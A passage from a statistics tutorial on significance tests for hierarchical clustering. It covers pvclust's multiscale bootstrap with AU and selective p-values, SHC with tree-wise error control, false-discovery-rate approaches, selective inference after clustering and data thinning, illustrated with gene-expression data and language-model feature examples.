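where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the example of the ball, d is 2. The curvature of a ball is the number of dimensions minus one, divided by twice the radius, or 0.3. Here c is −0.3 because the ball is the null region and the claim concerns everything outside it. The formulas then give 1.1% and 4.5% for the ball, close to the exact 1.2% and 4.0%.

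The region of a group in a tree usually bulges outwards because several separate distance comparisons bound it, as flat faces bound a crystal. This makes the bootstrap probability too low as a measure of confidence, at least for a group the researcher had in mind before seeing the tree.

Efron and Tibshirani estimate the curvature with a second round of resampling around the nearest point on the boundary. Finding this point is hard when the only way to locate the boundary is to run a clustering program. Shimodaira (2002) introduced the multiscale bootstrap in *An Approximately Unbiased Test of Phylogenetic Tree Selection* to avoid the search, and Shimodaira (2004) worked out the theory in *Approximately Unbiased Tests of Regions Using Multistep-Multiscale Bootstrap Resampling*. The method changes the size of the resamples. If the data contain n measurements and each resample contains n′,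 the variance of the resampled points changes by a factor of σ² = n/n′, so small resamples scatter widely. Relative to a wider scatter, the boundary is closer but bends more sharply: the distance becomes d/σ and the curvature becomes cσ. The bootstrap probability at that scale is therefore Φ(d/σ − cσ). Undoing Φ and multiplying by σ gives the normalised z-value:

```
σ × Φ⁻¹(bootstrap probability)  =  d − c × σ²
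```

This is a straight line in σ², with height d at σ² = 0 and slope −c. At σ² = 1, the ordinary bootstrap, its height is d − c. The corrected confidence uses d + c, the line's height at σ² = −1.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has recorded how strongly 40 features of a language model respond to each of 1,000 documents, and has clustered the features by average linkage. (The numbers here are invented.) Three of the features form a group in the tree. To test the group, the researcher takes these steps:

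1. Draw documents with replacement at several sample sizes, 10,000 times for each size.
2. Build the tree of the 40 features from each resample and count how often exactly the same three features form a group.
3. Turn each count into a proportion, apply Φ⁻¹ and multiply by σ.
4. Fit a line to the results as a function of σ².
5. Extend the line to σ² = −1 and apply Φ.

| Documents drawn | σ² | Reappearances in 10,000 | Φ⁻¹ of the proportion | Normalised z-value |
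|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 9,974 | 2.79 | 1.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 9,670 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8,643 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 2 | 6,897 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 4 | 4,801 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The last column falls by 0.4 whenever σ² rises by 1, so c is 0.4. The line reaches 1.5 at σ² = 0, so d is 1.5. Real counts would scatter around the line. The bootstrap probability is the proportion in the third row, 86%. The approximately unbiased (AU) value comes from extending the line to σ² = −1, where it reaches 1.9, and Φ(1.9) is 97%. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.029, so pvclust would mark the group as significant at the 5% level. A scale of −1 would require a sample of −1,000 documents, which is impossible. It is shorthand for adding the curvature where the ordinary bootstrap subtracts it.

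Shimodaira's 2004 paper tests the correction on a problem with a known p-value of 0.05, using ten observations in four dimensions and a ball as the null region. The ordinary bootstrap gives 0.0085, while the multiscale version, with resamples of 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21 observations, gives 0.0529. The theory assumes that some transformation would make the data approximately normal with a constant spread, though the researcher need not know which one. If no such transformation exists, the correction is only partial. For ten observations from an exponential distribution, again with an exact p-value of 0.05, the ordinary bootstrap gives 0.112 and the corrected one 0.075. With 1,000 observations the corrected value is 0.053, so the remaining error matters little for large collections of documents.

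Too few resamples can cause bigger errors. In an example from the guide to *pvclust*, by Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira, one group had an AU of 0.795 with a standard error of 0.73 after 1,000 resamples per size, and an AU of 1.000 with a negligible standard error after 10,000. They recommend 1,000 for a first look and 10,000 for the final analysis.

### Correcting for having seen the tree

The AU value is right for a group that the researcher named in advance. But pvclust calculates it for the groups that appear in the tree, and a group can appear by luck. Suppose the true point lies exactly on a flat boundary. The group then appears in half of all data sets. A test at the 10% level rejects the null hypothesis in 10% of all data sets, and the group appears in all of those. The error rate among trees that contain the group is therefore 20%.

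Terada and Shimodaira (2017) correct this in *Selective inference for the problem of regions via multiscale bootstrap*. They divide the AU p-value by the probability that the group would appear at all if the truth were on the boundary:

```
selective p-value  =  [1 − Φ(d + c)] / Φ(−c)
```

With a flat boundary, the denominator is one half, so the p-value doubles. If the region bulges, the group appears less than half of the time and the p-value more than doubles. In the invented example, the denominator is Φ(−0.4), or 0.345, so the p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.083. The selective value (SI) is one minus this p-value, or 92%. The group of three features passes the 95% threshold by AU but not by SI.

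Terada and Shimodaira calculated the error rates for a two-dimensional problem with a smoothly curved boundary, placing the truth at various points on the boundary. At a nominal level of 10%, the AU test rejected between 20% and 22% of the true null hypotheses selected for testing, and the SI test rejected between 9% and 10%. They then simulated pvclust on trees of three tissues with 1,000 genes and found similar behaviour.

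Corners are harder to test than smooth boundaries. If three items are equally far apart, each pair has a one-in-three chance of joining first, and the truth lies at a corner where three regions meet. In the two-dimensional version of this problem, AU rejected about 17% of the selected nulls. A double-bootstrap test, which agrees closely with the selective test on smooth boundaries, rejected only 4%, which was too cautious. Three equidistant items have no group structure, so this is the case a sceptic of a taxonomy would most want the test to handle well.

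A well-known dispute about mammals shows how AU, BP and SI can differ on real data. Shimodaira and Terada (2019), in *Selective Inference for Testing Trees and Edges in Phylogenetics*, reanalysed 3,414 positions in the proteins of six species. The best tree placed rabbits closer to humans than to mice. The group representing this placement had an AU value above 95%, but its BP and SI values were both below 95%. Later work with more species favoured rabbits and mice as the closer pair, so the group with the high AU value is probably wrong.

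Many published dendrograms show only AU and BP. Shimodaira and Terada point out that readers can calculate the selective value from these two, since Φ⁻¹(AU) is d + c and Φ⁻¹(BP) is d − c. For example, a group with an AU of 95% and a BP of 50% has d and c both equal to 0.82, which gives a selective p-value of 0.24 and is not significant. The package by Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira (2019), *Hierarchical Clustering with P-Values via Multiscale Bootstrap Resampling*, reports all three values.

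### Seventy-one groups of lung tissue

Terada and Shimodaira's main example is a set of 73 lung tissues, 67 of them tumours, with the activity of 916 genes in each. Apart from the single tissues and the complete set, the tree contains 71 groups, out of about 9.4 × 10²¹ that 73 tissues could form. They resampled the genes at 13 sizes, from 101 to 8,244, and built 10,000 trees at each. For four of the groups they report the counts and the extrapolated z-values, which give these results:

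| Group number | BP | AU | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| 62 | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| 57 | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 67 | 3% | 95% | 0% |

All three values strongly support groups 37 and 62. Group 57's AU value passes the 90% threshold that Terada and Shimodaira use, but its SI value does not.

Group 67 shows why a high AU beside a very low BP deserves little trust. It reappeared in only 338 of 10,000 resamples of the original size, and in only 14% of resamples with nine times as many genes. The normalised z-values do not follow a straight line, and two ways of extrapolating the fitted curve to −1 give AUs of 77% and 95%. The estimated distance is negative, which is impossible for a group in the tree. Terada and Shimodaira set its selective p-value to 1.

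AU is still the right value for a group that was predicted before looking at the data. In the lung tree, the six tissues without tumours form a group that a scientist could have predicted this way. Similarly, a researcher who predicts that a model's features for the days of the week will form a group can test that with AU. A researcher who first notices the group in the tree needs to use SI instead.

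Neither value is corrected for the number of groups tested. Terada and Shimodaira control the error rate for each group separately, and leave combining this with a family-wise correction to future work. If 71 unsupported groups each had a 10% chance of a false rejection, about seven would pass. SHC does control the family-wise error rate down a tree, but it tests a different null hypothesis from pvclust, so comparing their power means little.

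### What a "true" group is

In pvclust, a group is true if the clustering algorithm would produce it from unlimited measurements. Terada and Shimodaira acknowledge that such groups "could be very poor representations of reality". A tree of 40 items always contains 38 groups besides the single items and the whole set. So unless some of the true distances are equal, there are 38 true groups, and with enough data the test will support all of them.

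If five items have true positions of 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6 on a line, their spacing is nearly even and a plot would show no obvious groups. Average linkage still joins the first two items, then the third and fourth, and then adds the fifth to the second pair. With enough measurements of each position, almost every resample would give the same tree, and all three groups would have bootstrap values near 100%. Another linkage rule may produce different groups from the same true positions, with equally strong support.

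More measurements do not remove every kind of noise either. Terada and Shimodaira note that random measurement error adds the same amount to the average squared distance between two items however many genes there are. If some items are noisier than others, they will look farther from everything else, and even a tree built from unlimited data will include that distortion.

Biologists have met this problem in practice. The probably mistaken placement of rabbits has been attributed to long-branch attraction, in which lineages that have changed a lot look misleadingly similar. More positions from the same six species would only have strengthened the error, whereas adding species changed the best tree. *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* (Sharma and Kumar, 2025) describes a related failure. When biologists join hundreds or thousands of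 stretches of genome into one data set, the standard bootstrap can give very high support to wrong groups because it ignores differences in signal between stretches. A collection of documents that mixes code, fiction and legal text could have the same problem, since the tree of features for the whole collection need not hold for any of its parts.

A high SI value is therefore evidence that a group does not depend on which measurements happened to be sampled. A group that fails the test should not get a name in a taxonomy without other evidence. But passing the test does not imply that a gap separates the group from its neighbours or that its members share a cause.

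### What the bootstrap resamples

SigClust treats the patients as the sample and the genes as fixed, so its result applies to other patients from the same population. In pvclust, the genes are the sample and the 73 tissues are fixed, so the result applies to the same tissues with other genes, not to new patients. Felsenstein already stated that treating characters as the sample requires that the biologist drew them independently and that they evolved independently.

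A language model's features can meet the condition if the researcher clusters them by their activity over many documents, because the features are a fixed list and the documents are a sample from a larger population. The researcher should resample whole documents, since tokens from the same document are not independent. The result applies only to the dictionary of features that was clustered, not to dictionaries from autoencoders trained with other random seeds.

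The multiscale bootstrap also suits clustering models by the test questions they fail, since the models are fixed and the questions are the sample. It is less promising for clustering questions by the models that fail them. FailureScope describes each task by which of 18 models fail it, so a bootstrap of its groups of tasks would have to resample the models. Eighteen is a small sample, and the models are far from independent draws because language models often share training data and methods.

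The condition fails for prompts or failure cases that a researcher clusters by their embeddings. The items are the texts, and the measurements are the coordinates of the embedding, perhaps 1,000 of them. One network learned these coordinates together, so they are not a random sample from a larger supply, and a researcher could not observe the same prompts with unlimited coordinates. Pvclust will still accept such a table and print values for every group.

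The results would also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating all the embeddings leaves every straight-line distance unchanged, and so leaves the tree unchanged. If two groups of failure cases differ by a small amount in each of 1,000 coordinates, any resample of the coordinates will preserve the difference. But a rotation can put the whole difference on one coordinate. A resample of 1,000 coordinates misses that coordinate with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, and the difference is then lost. The groups would have strong support before the rotation and weak support after it, even though the distances and the tree are the same.

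Resampling the failure cases themselves would match the uncertainty better, but pvclust cannot do this. It counts a group as reappearing only if exactly the same items form it, and a resample leaves out about 37% of the items. The stability scores that von Luxburg surveys can handle such resamples, but they don't correct for curvature or give a p-value for any single group.

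## How can every split in a tree be tested without accumulating false splits?

SigClust tests one split, but a dendrogram of 300 items has 299 splits. Testing only those with more than ten items beneath them still leaves 31 in a balanced tree. If none of the splits were real, 31 independent tests at the 0.05 level would have an 80% chance of at least one false rejection.

Plain Bonferroni prevents false splits from accumulating by giving every split an equal share of the 0.05 error rate. The top split involves all the data and is usually the main division of a taxonomy, but it gets the same tiny cutoff as a split of three items at the bottom. Kimes and colleagues tested a tree of 337 breast tumours whose top split had a p-value of 0.00057. An equal share among 336 splits is 0.00015, so Bonferroni would have found no clusters. Their method, SHC, gives the top split the full 0.05.

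### Cutoffs that shrink down the tree

SHC takes its cutoffs from a procedure that Meinshausen published in 2008 for a different problem, which Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2013), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, describe and extend. A researcher has many correlated variables and wants to know which of them help to predict an outcome. The researcher arranges the variables in a tree, tests the whole set, and moves on to smaller groups only where the larger group passed. For a dendrogram, the cutoff is

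```
cutoff at a node  =  α × (items under the node − 1) / (all items − 1)
```

where α is the family-wise error rate that the researcher will accept. Testing starts at the root, where the cutoff is α itself. If the p-value is below the cutoff, the researcher accepts the split and tests the two nodes below it. Otherwise that branch ends, and nothing beneath it gets a test. With 1,000 failure cases and α = 0.05, a node with 400 cases has a cutoff of 0.020, and one with 20 cases has a cutoff of about 0.001.

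The procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α, whether or not the tests are independent. To see why, consider, on each branch, the highest node that contains only a single cluster. The procedure cannot reach anything below such a node without first rejecting the null hypothesis there, so every series of false splits starts at one of these nodes. The nodes have no items in common, so their cutoffs add up to at most α. If each node has a valid p-value, the probability of at least one false rejection among them is no more than that sum. *Multiple testing along a tree* (Ehm et al.) proves a general version for any tree of hypotheses.

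Meinshausen's procedure has a refinement that raises some of the cutoffs, but it does not apply to clustering. The refinement relies on the fact that if a group of variables helps to predict an outcome, at least one of its two halves must help too. A set of items that contains two clusters can divide into halves that each contain only one, so neither half has a real split.

### How SHC tests one split

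At each node it reaches, SHC fits a Gaussian to only the items under that node and simulates data sets from it, as SigClust does. It then builds a dendrogram from each simulated data set, using the same distance and linkage rule as for the real data. Finally, it compares the cluster index of the real split with those of the top splits in the simulated dendrograms.

The main change from SigClust is building trees from the simulated data instead of splitting it with 2-means. A tree built from the bottom up rarely finds the tightest possible split, so comparing it with 2-means splits would make the test too strict. Kimes and colleagues mostly use Ward's linkage, which always joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the within-group sum of squares. They also tried measuring a split by the height of the join instead of the cluster index, but this was usually less powerful.

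SHC fits a separate Gaussian at each node, so each node needs a minimum number of items, which was ten in the simulations. As in SigClust, shifting or rotating the data must not change the distances. Distances based on the correlation between two items do change, so a researcher who uses them has to estimate the complete covariance matrix, which is difficult when there are more dimensions than items.

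### Three cancers in one tree

As a test on real data, Kimes and colleagues pooled 100 tumours from each of three cancers: lung adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, and squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck. They clustered the 300 tumours by the activity of the 500 most variable genes, without using the diagnoses. The tree grouped nine tumours with the wrong cancer. With α = 0.05, SHC made five tests:

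| Tumours under the node | Number | Cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 0.050 | 9.18 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both squamous cell cancers | 193 | 0.032 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 107 | 0.018 | not significant |
| Head and neck | 100 | 0.017 | not significant |
| Lung squamous cell | 93 | 0.015 | not significant |

The procedure therefore accepted the top two splits and stopped with three groups, one for each cancer. The last three cutoffs add up to just under 0.05, as the proof requires. (The two small p-values are Gaussian-fit values.)

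The tree of 337 breast tumours gave a less complete result. SHC accepted the top split, which separated the luminal tumours from the rest, and a later split that separated most of the basal tumours (p-value 0.0172, cutoff 0.027). The next node contained mainly HER2-enriched and normal-like tumours, which are separate subtypes in the standard classification. Its p-value of 0.0293 would be significant in a single test, but the cutoff had fallen to 0.018. SHC may have missed a real division here because it corrects for many tests.

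### SHC and pvclust in simulations

Kimes and colleagues first measured false positives on data from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. SHC found no false clusters in 100 runs of each setting in their main table. Across a larger set of supplementary settings, it produced at most one false positive per 100 runs. SHC is therefore conservative, like the combined version of SigClust.

Ward's linkage may partly explain this result. SHC estimated the eigenvalues by soft thresholding, which made SigClust find false clusters in 70 of 100 runs with 100 observations and one eigenvalue of 10, but SHC found none in the same setting. Ward's linkage is probably less sensitive than 2-means to a single long axis in nearly round data, so other linkage rules may not prevent false splits as well.

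They then simulated three round groups of 50 points, with centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The numbers below are the runs, out of 100, in which each method found exactly three significant groups:

| Distance between centres | SHC | SHC with ordinary SigClust tests | pvclust (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 52 |

In a repetition of the experiment, SHC scored 78 and pvclust scored 0 at a distance of 8. The second column shows how much re-clustering the simulated data matters when groups are hard to detect. SHC's perfect scores at the larger distances also mean that it never divided any of the three groups further, which is some evidence that it avoids false splits lower in the tree.

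The comparison with pvclust is less informative than it looks. In a similar experiment with two groups, the average bootstrap probability was only about 60% even when the groups' centres were 20 standard deviations apart. This is roughly the result to expect if the simulation put the whole difference on one of the 1,000 coordinates, because 37% of resamples would leave that coordinate out.

Pvclust also found no significant groups among the 300 tumours, where the differences surely involve many genes. The p-values for the three cancers were 0.26, 0.28 and 0.13. This is likely because pvclust counts a group as reappearing only if it has exactly the same members. With about 100 tumours in each group, a single borderline tumour changing sides is enough to prevent a match. SHC does not test whether each tumour would stay in its group, so it can support the existence of three clusters even when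 the membership of some tumours is doubtful.

### What happens when groups overlap

The proof of error control requires valid p-values, which Kimes and colleagues establish only under two conditions. First, the covariance matrix of the Gaussian must be known, but in practice SHC has to estimate its eigenvalues. Second, the items under a node must be a complete sample from one Gaussian. This holds at the root if the data contain a single cluster, and at lower nodes if the groups are so far apart that each split divides them perfectly.

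Overlapping groups do not meet the second condition, because the split above them cuts off part of each. Suppose two equally large normal groups lie on a line with their centres three standard deviations apart, and the tree cuts them at the midpoint. Each piece loses its own group's tail beyond the cut and gains the other group's tail. The best two-way split of such a piece has a cluster index of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for a complete normal distribution, so the piece looks more clustered than a complete group would. The index is 0.32 when the centres are two standard deviations apart and 0.35 when they are four apart.

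The difference is small, but the test will detect it in a large sample. With about 340 items in each piece, the test would split a piece again roughly half the time, and with several thousand it would almost always do so. The rejection is technically correct because the piece isn't Gaussian, but it would still lead a researcher to name four groups where there are two.

This can happen even if the researcher tests the groups on new data, because assigning new items to the same groups divides them at the same boundary. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) similarly reports that ordinary tests for a difference between two groups still have far too high an error rate when one data set is used to define the groups and another to test them.

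Round groups in several dimensions have some protection against false splits. Cutting off part of a group reduces its variance in the direction of the cut, so the best next split usually divides it along a different axis, where the data are still normally distributed. The risk is greatest for elongated groups that lie end to end. Kimes and colleagues simulated only round groups, so their results do not show how often SHC makes this mistake. Activations often vary strongly along a few directions, so a researcher could estimate the error rate for them by running the whole procedure on simulated groups that are elongated and overlap.

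Kimes and colleagues discuss the related case in which SHC wrongly splits a single Gaussian and then tests the halves. They describe further rejections there as true but uninteresting, and point out that the stopping rule limits them because they can occur only after an earlier mistake. When two real groups overlap, however, the split above them is correct, so the stopping rule gives no protection against further rejections.

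### Groups that a top-down test misses

The stopping rule can also hide real groups. If the root split fails its test, SHC returns a single cluster, even if there are clear groups further down the tree. The root test is harder to pass when there are many groups, because a two-way split can account for only a small part of the differences among them.

For equally large, very compact groups that are all the same distance apart, it is possible to calculate how much harder. With K groups, the best split of the data has a cluster index of 1 − 1/(K − 1), while a Gaussian cloud with the same variances has an index of 1 − 0.64/(K − 1). The gap between the two is 0.36 for two groups, 0.12 for four and only 0.02 for twenty. In the simulations of Kimes and colleagues with 50 points per group and centres 8 apart, SHC found the right number of groups in 97 of 100 runs for two groups, 84 for three and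 31 for four. (Finding more groups also requires more rejections, which accounts for some of the decline.)

Biologists have tested this kind of method on a larger scale. They cluster thousands of individual cells by gene activity to find cell types, and an algorithm that splits too readily can lead them to report types that do not exist. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, warn that ignoring known sources of variation makes researchers overconfident about new cell types. Their paper extends SHC to such data with a method called sc-SHC, which can build its own clusters or test clusters from another algorithm.

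In *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024) compared their own method, CHOIR, with sc-SHC and 13 others. On 25 simulated data sets with only one type of cell, only CHOIR, sc-SHC and SC3 consistently avoided finding extra clusters. Five of the other methods cannot return just one cluster. But sc-SHC merged some distinct groups in some of the more complex simulations and in a real data set of 48,879 cells from 190 cancer cell lines, where only CHOIR separated all 190. Sant and colleagues attribute such errors to testing from the top down, since large differences within a mixed group can mask the signal that separates it from another.

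CHOIR instead starts with a tree that has too many branches and works upwards. At each branching point, it trains a classifier on half the cells to predict which of the two clusters a cell belongs to, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half. It repeats this with shuffled cluster labels, and merges the clusters unless the real labels are significantly easier to predict, at the 0.05 level after Bonferroni correction.

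Sant and colleagues also checked the clusters against measurements that the algorithms had not used. They clustered 159,827 blood cells by gene activity, then looked for differences between clusters in 228 surface proteins. Every CHOIR cluster they compared differed from its neighbours in several proteins. sc-SHC produced fewer clusters, yet some of them showed no protein differences from their neighbours, which suggests that it had both merged real groups and split others needlessly.

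These comparisons come from CHOIR's own paper. CHOIR can keep two clusters where there is only a continuous gradient, because its null hypothesis is based on shuffled labels. Those labels are impossible to predict, while a classifier can easily learn to tell apart the two halves of a single stretched cloud. SHC handles gradients better because its simulated clouds are as stretched as the real data. A researcher who clusters activations may have to choose between a test that misses some groups in a large collection and one that can mistake a gradient for two groups.

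### Controlling the share of false splits

Another way to find more groups is to allow a few mistakes. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected proportion of rejections that are false. If a procedure controls it at 5% and accepts 40 splits, about two may be false, whereas family-wise control aims to avoid any false splits. When the data contain no clusters, every rejection is false and the two error rates are equal, so FDR control provides no extra power to detect whether any clusters exist.

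Mandozzi and Bühlmann thought in 2013 that extending their hierarchical method to the FDR would be very challenging, because the p-values in a tree depend on one another. *Controlling the False Split Rate in Tree-Based Aggregation* (Shao, Bien and Javanmard, 2024) has since introduced a top-down procedure for a tree known in advance. The procedure controls the false split rate, which is the expected proportion of splits that are unnecessary. A node wrongly divided into 80 branches counts as 79 false splits instead of one. In a dendrogram, where every node has two branches, the false split rate is identical to the FDR.

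The cutoffs in these FDR procedures loosen as they accept more splits. Near the root, they can be stricter than Meinshausen's. In the tree of 300 tumours, the formula for independent p-values gives the second split a cutoff of about 0.007, compared with 0.032 in SHC. Later cutoffs can be looser than Meinshausen's. In a tree of 1,000 items where the procedure has already accepted 30 splits, a node with 50 items would have a cutoff of about 0.011, compared with Meinshausen's 0.0025. FDR control is therefore useful for a large taxonomy with many real groups, but can be a disadvantage for a small one.

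FDR control also has a problem specific to clustering. Shao and colleagues assume that if a node has no real division, neither do any of the nodes below it. This holds when the null hypothesis is that all the items under a node have the same mean. But if a test wrongly splits a single Gaussian cluster, the halves are not Gaussian, so splitting them again counts as correct. One false split followed by four "correct" splits of its fragments would give a false discovery proportion of 20%, although all five splits are useless. Splitting the fragments further would lower the proportion even more. Family-wise control avoids this problem because it counts the first false split as a failure regardless of what happens below it.

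*Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (Bongiorno, Miccichè and Mantegna, 2019) applies FDR control to a different null hypothesis. It tests whether a group's two halves are closer to each other than the group is to its neighbour in the tree. Like pvclust, the method resamples the measurements, but it is much faster because it keeps the groups fixed and recalculates only the average distances between them. In one of the paper's examples, the halves join at a distance of 0.95 and the group joins its neighbour at 0.96. The order reverses in a third of the resamples, so the group fails. When the halves join at 0.88 instead, the order reverses in only 0.3% of resamples, and the group passes.

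Bongiorno and colleagues use the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for testing every group. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts every group up to that point. They note that researchers often use pvclust without such a correction, which can produce false positives. They report high accuracy for their own method on simulated data with known nested groups.

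However, their test does not fully guard against false groups. Even in pure noise, average linkage always joins a group's halves at a smaller distance than it joins the group to its neighbour, so the observed difference always favours the group. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this bias, because the bias comes from using the same data to choose the groups and to test them.

### Choosing an error rate

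Family-wise control suits a taxonomy with a few main categories that other people will build on. If a developer plans a separate remedy for each of five types of failure, one false split near the top wastes effort and undermines the categories beneath it. Since the root is tested at the full α, the correction reduces power only slightly near the top, where a false split would do the most harm.

SHC's threshold is too strict for a search through many small groups. A cluster of 20 cases among 1,000 needs a p-value below 0.00095 before SHC will split it further, and 1,000 simulations cannot measure a p-value that small. The researcher would need perhaps 10,000 simulations at that node, and even then 20 cases in a high-dimensional space provide little power. FDR control makes more sense if the aim is to list possible failure modes and check each on new cases, because missing a rare but dangerous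 one may be worse than investigating several false leads. This holds as long as the researcher treats the groups as candidates until the new cases confirm them.

A simpler option is to keep family-wise control and raise α. The software guide for sc-SHC, *Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data*, recommends a more lenient value than the default of 0.05 when the goal is discovery. Setting α to 0.10 would have doubled every cutoff in the tree of breast tumours, and the third split, with a p-value of 0.0293, would have passed its new cutoff of 0.036. The researcher has to choose α before seeing the p-values, along with whether the family is one tree or includes the trees for other layers and models.

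## Why can groups found by clustering not be compared with ordinary tests?

A standard test, such as a t-test, will nearly always show that groups found by clustering differ, because the algorithm formed them by putting similar items together. SigClust and SHC are slower methods that judge a split by clustering simulated data in the same way as the real data.

If 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution are split in the middle, like the bell curve in the earlier example, the two halves average about 0.8 and −0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 within each half. A t-test divides the difference of 1.6 by its standard error of 0.12, which gives a t of about 13 and a p-value of around 10⁻²³. Even 20 numbers would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

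The t-test is correct when group membership does not depend on the numbers. If a coin toss had decided each number's group, the difference would usually be less than 0.4. The cut instead guarantees a difference of about 1.6, and a larger sample only makes the p-value smaller. Statisticians call using the same data to form groups and to test them "double dipping". Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, note that Seurat, a leading program for analysing single-cell data, runs such tests on its clusters, with a warning to interpret the p-values cautiously.

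### Why a second sample does not help

Collecting new data, the usual remedy for a hypothesis that came from the old data, does not help here because each number's value still determines its group. Suppose the researcher draws another 100 numbers and splits them at zero again. The new numbers did not influence where the cut was made, but the two groups still average about 0.8 and −0.8, so the t-test gives much the same p-value.

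Gao and colleagues show this with points in two dimensions. They cluster a training set, assign each test point to a cluster based on its three nearest training points, and compare the clusters using only the test points. Across 2,000 data sets with no real clusters, the p-values were far too small.

The second sample confirms only that numbers above zero are larger than numbers below it. A useful test needs a null hypothesis that treats the two halves as the same. Gao and colleagues therefore describe each observation as a true mean plus random noise. Their null hypothesis is that the average true mean is the same in both clusters. This holds in the example, where all 100 numbers have a true mean of zero and the spread is entirely noise.

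### Comparing only with data that give the same clusters

Selective inference, which also underlies the selective p-value in pvclust, compares the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same clusters. The test of Gao and colleagues works as follows:

1. Cluster the data, pick two clusters and measure the distance between their centres.
2. Fix everything else about the data, including the direction from one centre to the other and the position of each item relative to its own centre.
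3. Slide the two clusters together and apart along that direction, and find all the distances at which the algorithm still returns both clusters.
4. Take the distribution that the distance would have under the null hypothesis if the groups had been chosen in advance, and keep only the distances found in step 3.
5. The p-value is the share of this truncated distribution at or above the observed distance.

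The distribution in step 4 is a scaled chi distribution, which describes the length of a vector of independent normal numbers. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ items and noise with standard deviation σ, the scale is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). In one example from the paper, the centres are 4 apart and average linkage finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore measures how unusual a distance of 4 is among distances of 2.8 or more.

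This works for the 100 normal numbers because the number closest to the cut is typically only about 0.0125 away from it. Moving the halves together by 0.025 would carry that number across the cut and change the groups, so the truncated distribution starts at about 1.571, just below the observed 1.596. With a scale of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.37 instead of 10⁻²³. If the data were two groups of 50 with centres six standard deviations apart, the closest number would be about half a standard deviation from the cut. The groups could then move a whole standard deviation closer together before the grouping changed, and the p-value would be around 10⁻⁶⁰.

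The evidence therefore depends on how far the clusters can move towards each other before the algorithm groups the items differently. A few items near the boundary can leave a real difference undetected. Gao and colleagues found this in measurements of 107 penguins. Two clusters of the same species had a p-value of 0.59, compared with 0.004 from the ordinary test. But three of the five pairs of clusters containing different species also had p-values above 0.05, although they looked well separated in a plot.

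### Error rates and power

In simulations without clusters, the selective p-values were uniformly distributed, as valid p-values should be, for four linkage rules and up to 100 dimensions. Gao and colleagues then divided 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, all the selective p-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

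Power rises with the distance between groups, but it may not rise with the number of items. When a large sample of numbers from two equal normal groups with known noise is cut at its mean, the calculated power at the 0.05 level is about 29% if the group centres are two standard deviations apart, 61% at three and 85% at four. These figures are the same for 1,000 items as for 100,000. More items make each group's average more precise, but they also put items closer to the cut, and the two effects cancel out. SigClust's power, by contrast, approaches 100% in large samples if the groups are far enough apart.

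The noise level is also rarely known. Gao and colleagues prove that the test still controls the error rate in large samples if the noise level is overestimated. The standard deviation of the whole data set is an easy overestimate to compute, because it includes the differences between groups. In the calculation above, using it would cut the power from 61% to 20% for groups three standard deviations apart. Chen and Witten recommend an estimate based on medians, which large differences in a small part of the data hardly affect.

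Chen and Witten extend the test to k-means. Finding every sequence of assignments that could lead k-means to the same final clusters would take too long, so their test considers only data that would give the same assignments at every iteration. This keeps the error rate correct but loses some power. When they divided 1,000 memory T cells into five clusters, the ordinary test found all five distinct, even after correction for multiple tests. Their test found no significant difference between any pair.

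Chen and Witten had to add random noise to every pixel in their images of handwritten digits, because the pixels near the edges never vary and their statistical model requires noise in every dimension. Sparse autoencoder features that are zero for almost every input would cause the same problem.

The basic test also requires the researcher to choose the pair of clusters without looking at the data, because picking the two that are farthest apart would bring the selection problem back. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) develops tests for several pairs at once, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one measurement at a time.

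### Splitting each observation into independent parts

Another approach avoids the need to analyse the clustering algorithm. Data thinning splits every observation into two independent parts, so that the researcher can cluster the items using the first part and compare the clusters using the second. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give recipes for many distributions. To split a normal observation x into equal parts, the computer draws a random number w from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ/2:

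```
first part  =  x/2 + w
second part =  x/2 − w
```

Each part contains half of the original noise and all of the added noise w, which has opposite signs in the two parts. If σ is correct, the correlations caused by the two kinds of noise cancel exactly. In the example of 100 normal numbers, a cut based on the first parts is independent of the second parts, so a t-test on the second parts is valid. Data fission, an earlier proposal, gives the same split for normal data up to a change of scale. For many other distributions, its two parts are dependent, which complicates the test. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) extends independent splits to more distributions, but *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) points out that such splits are impossible for some distributions.

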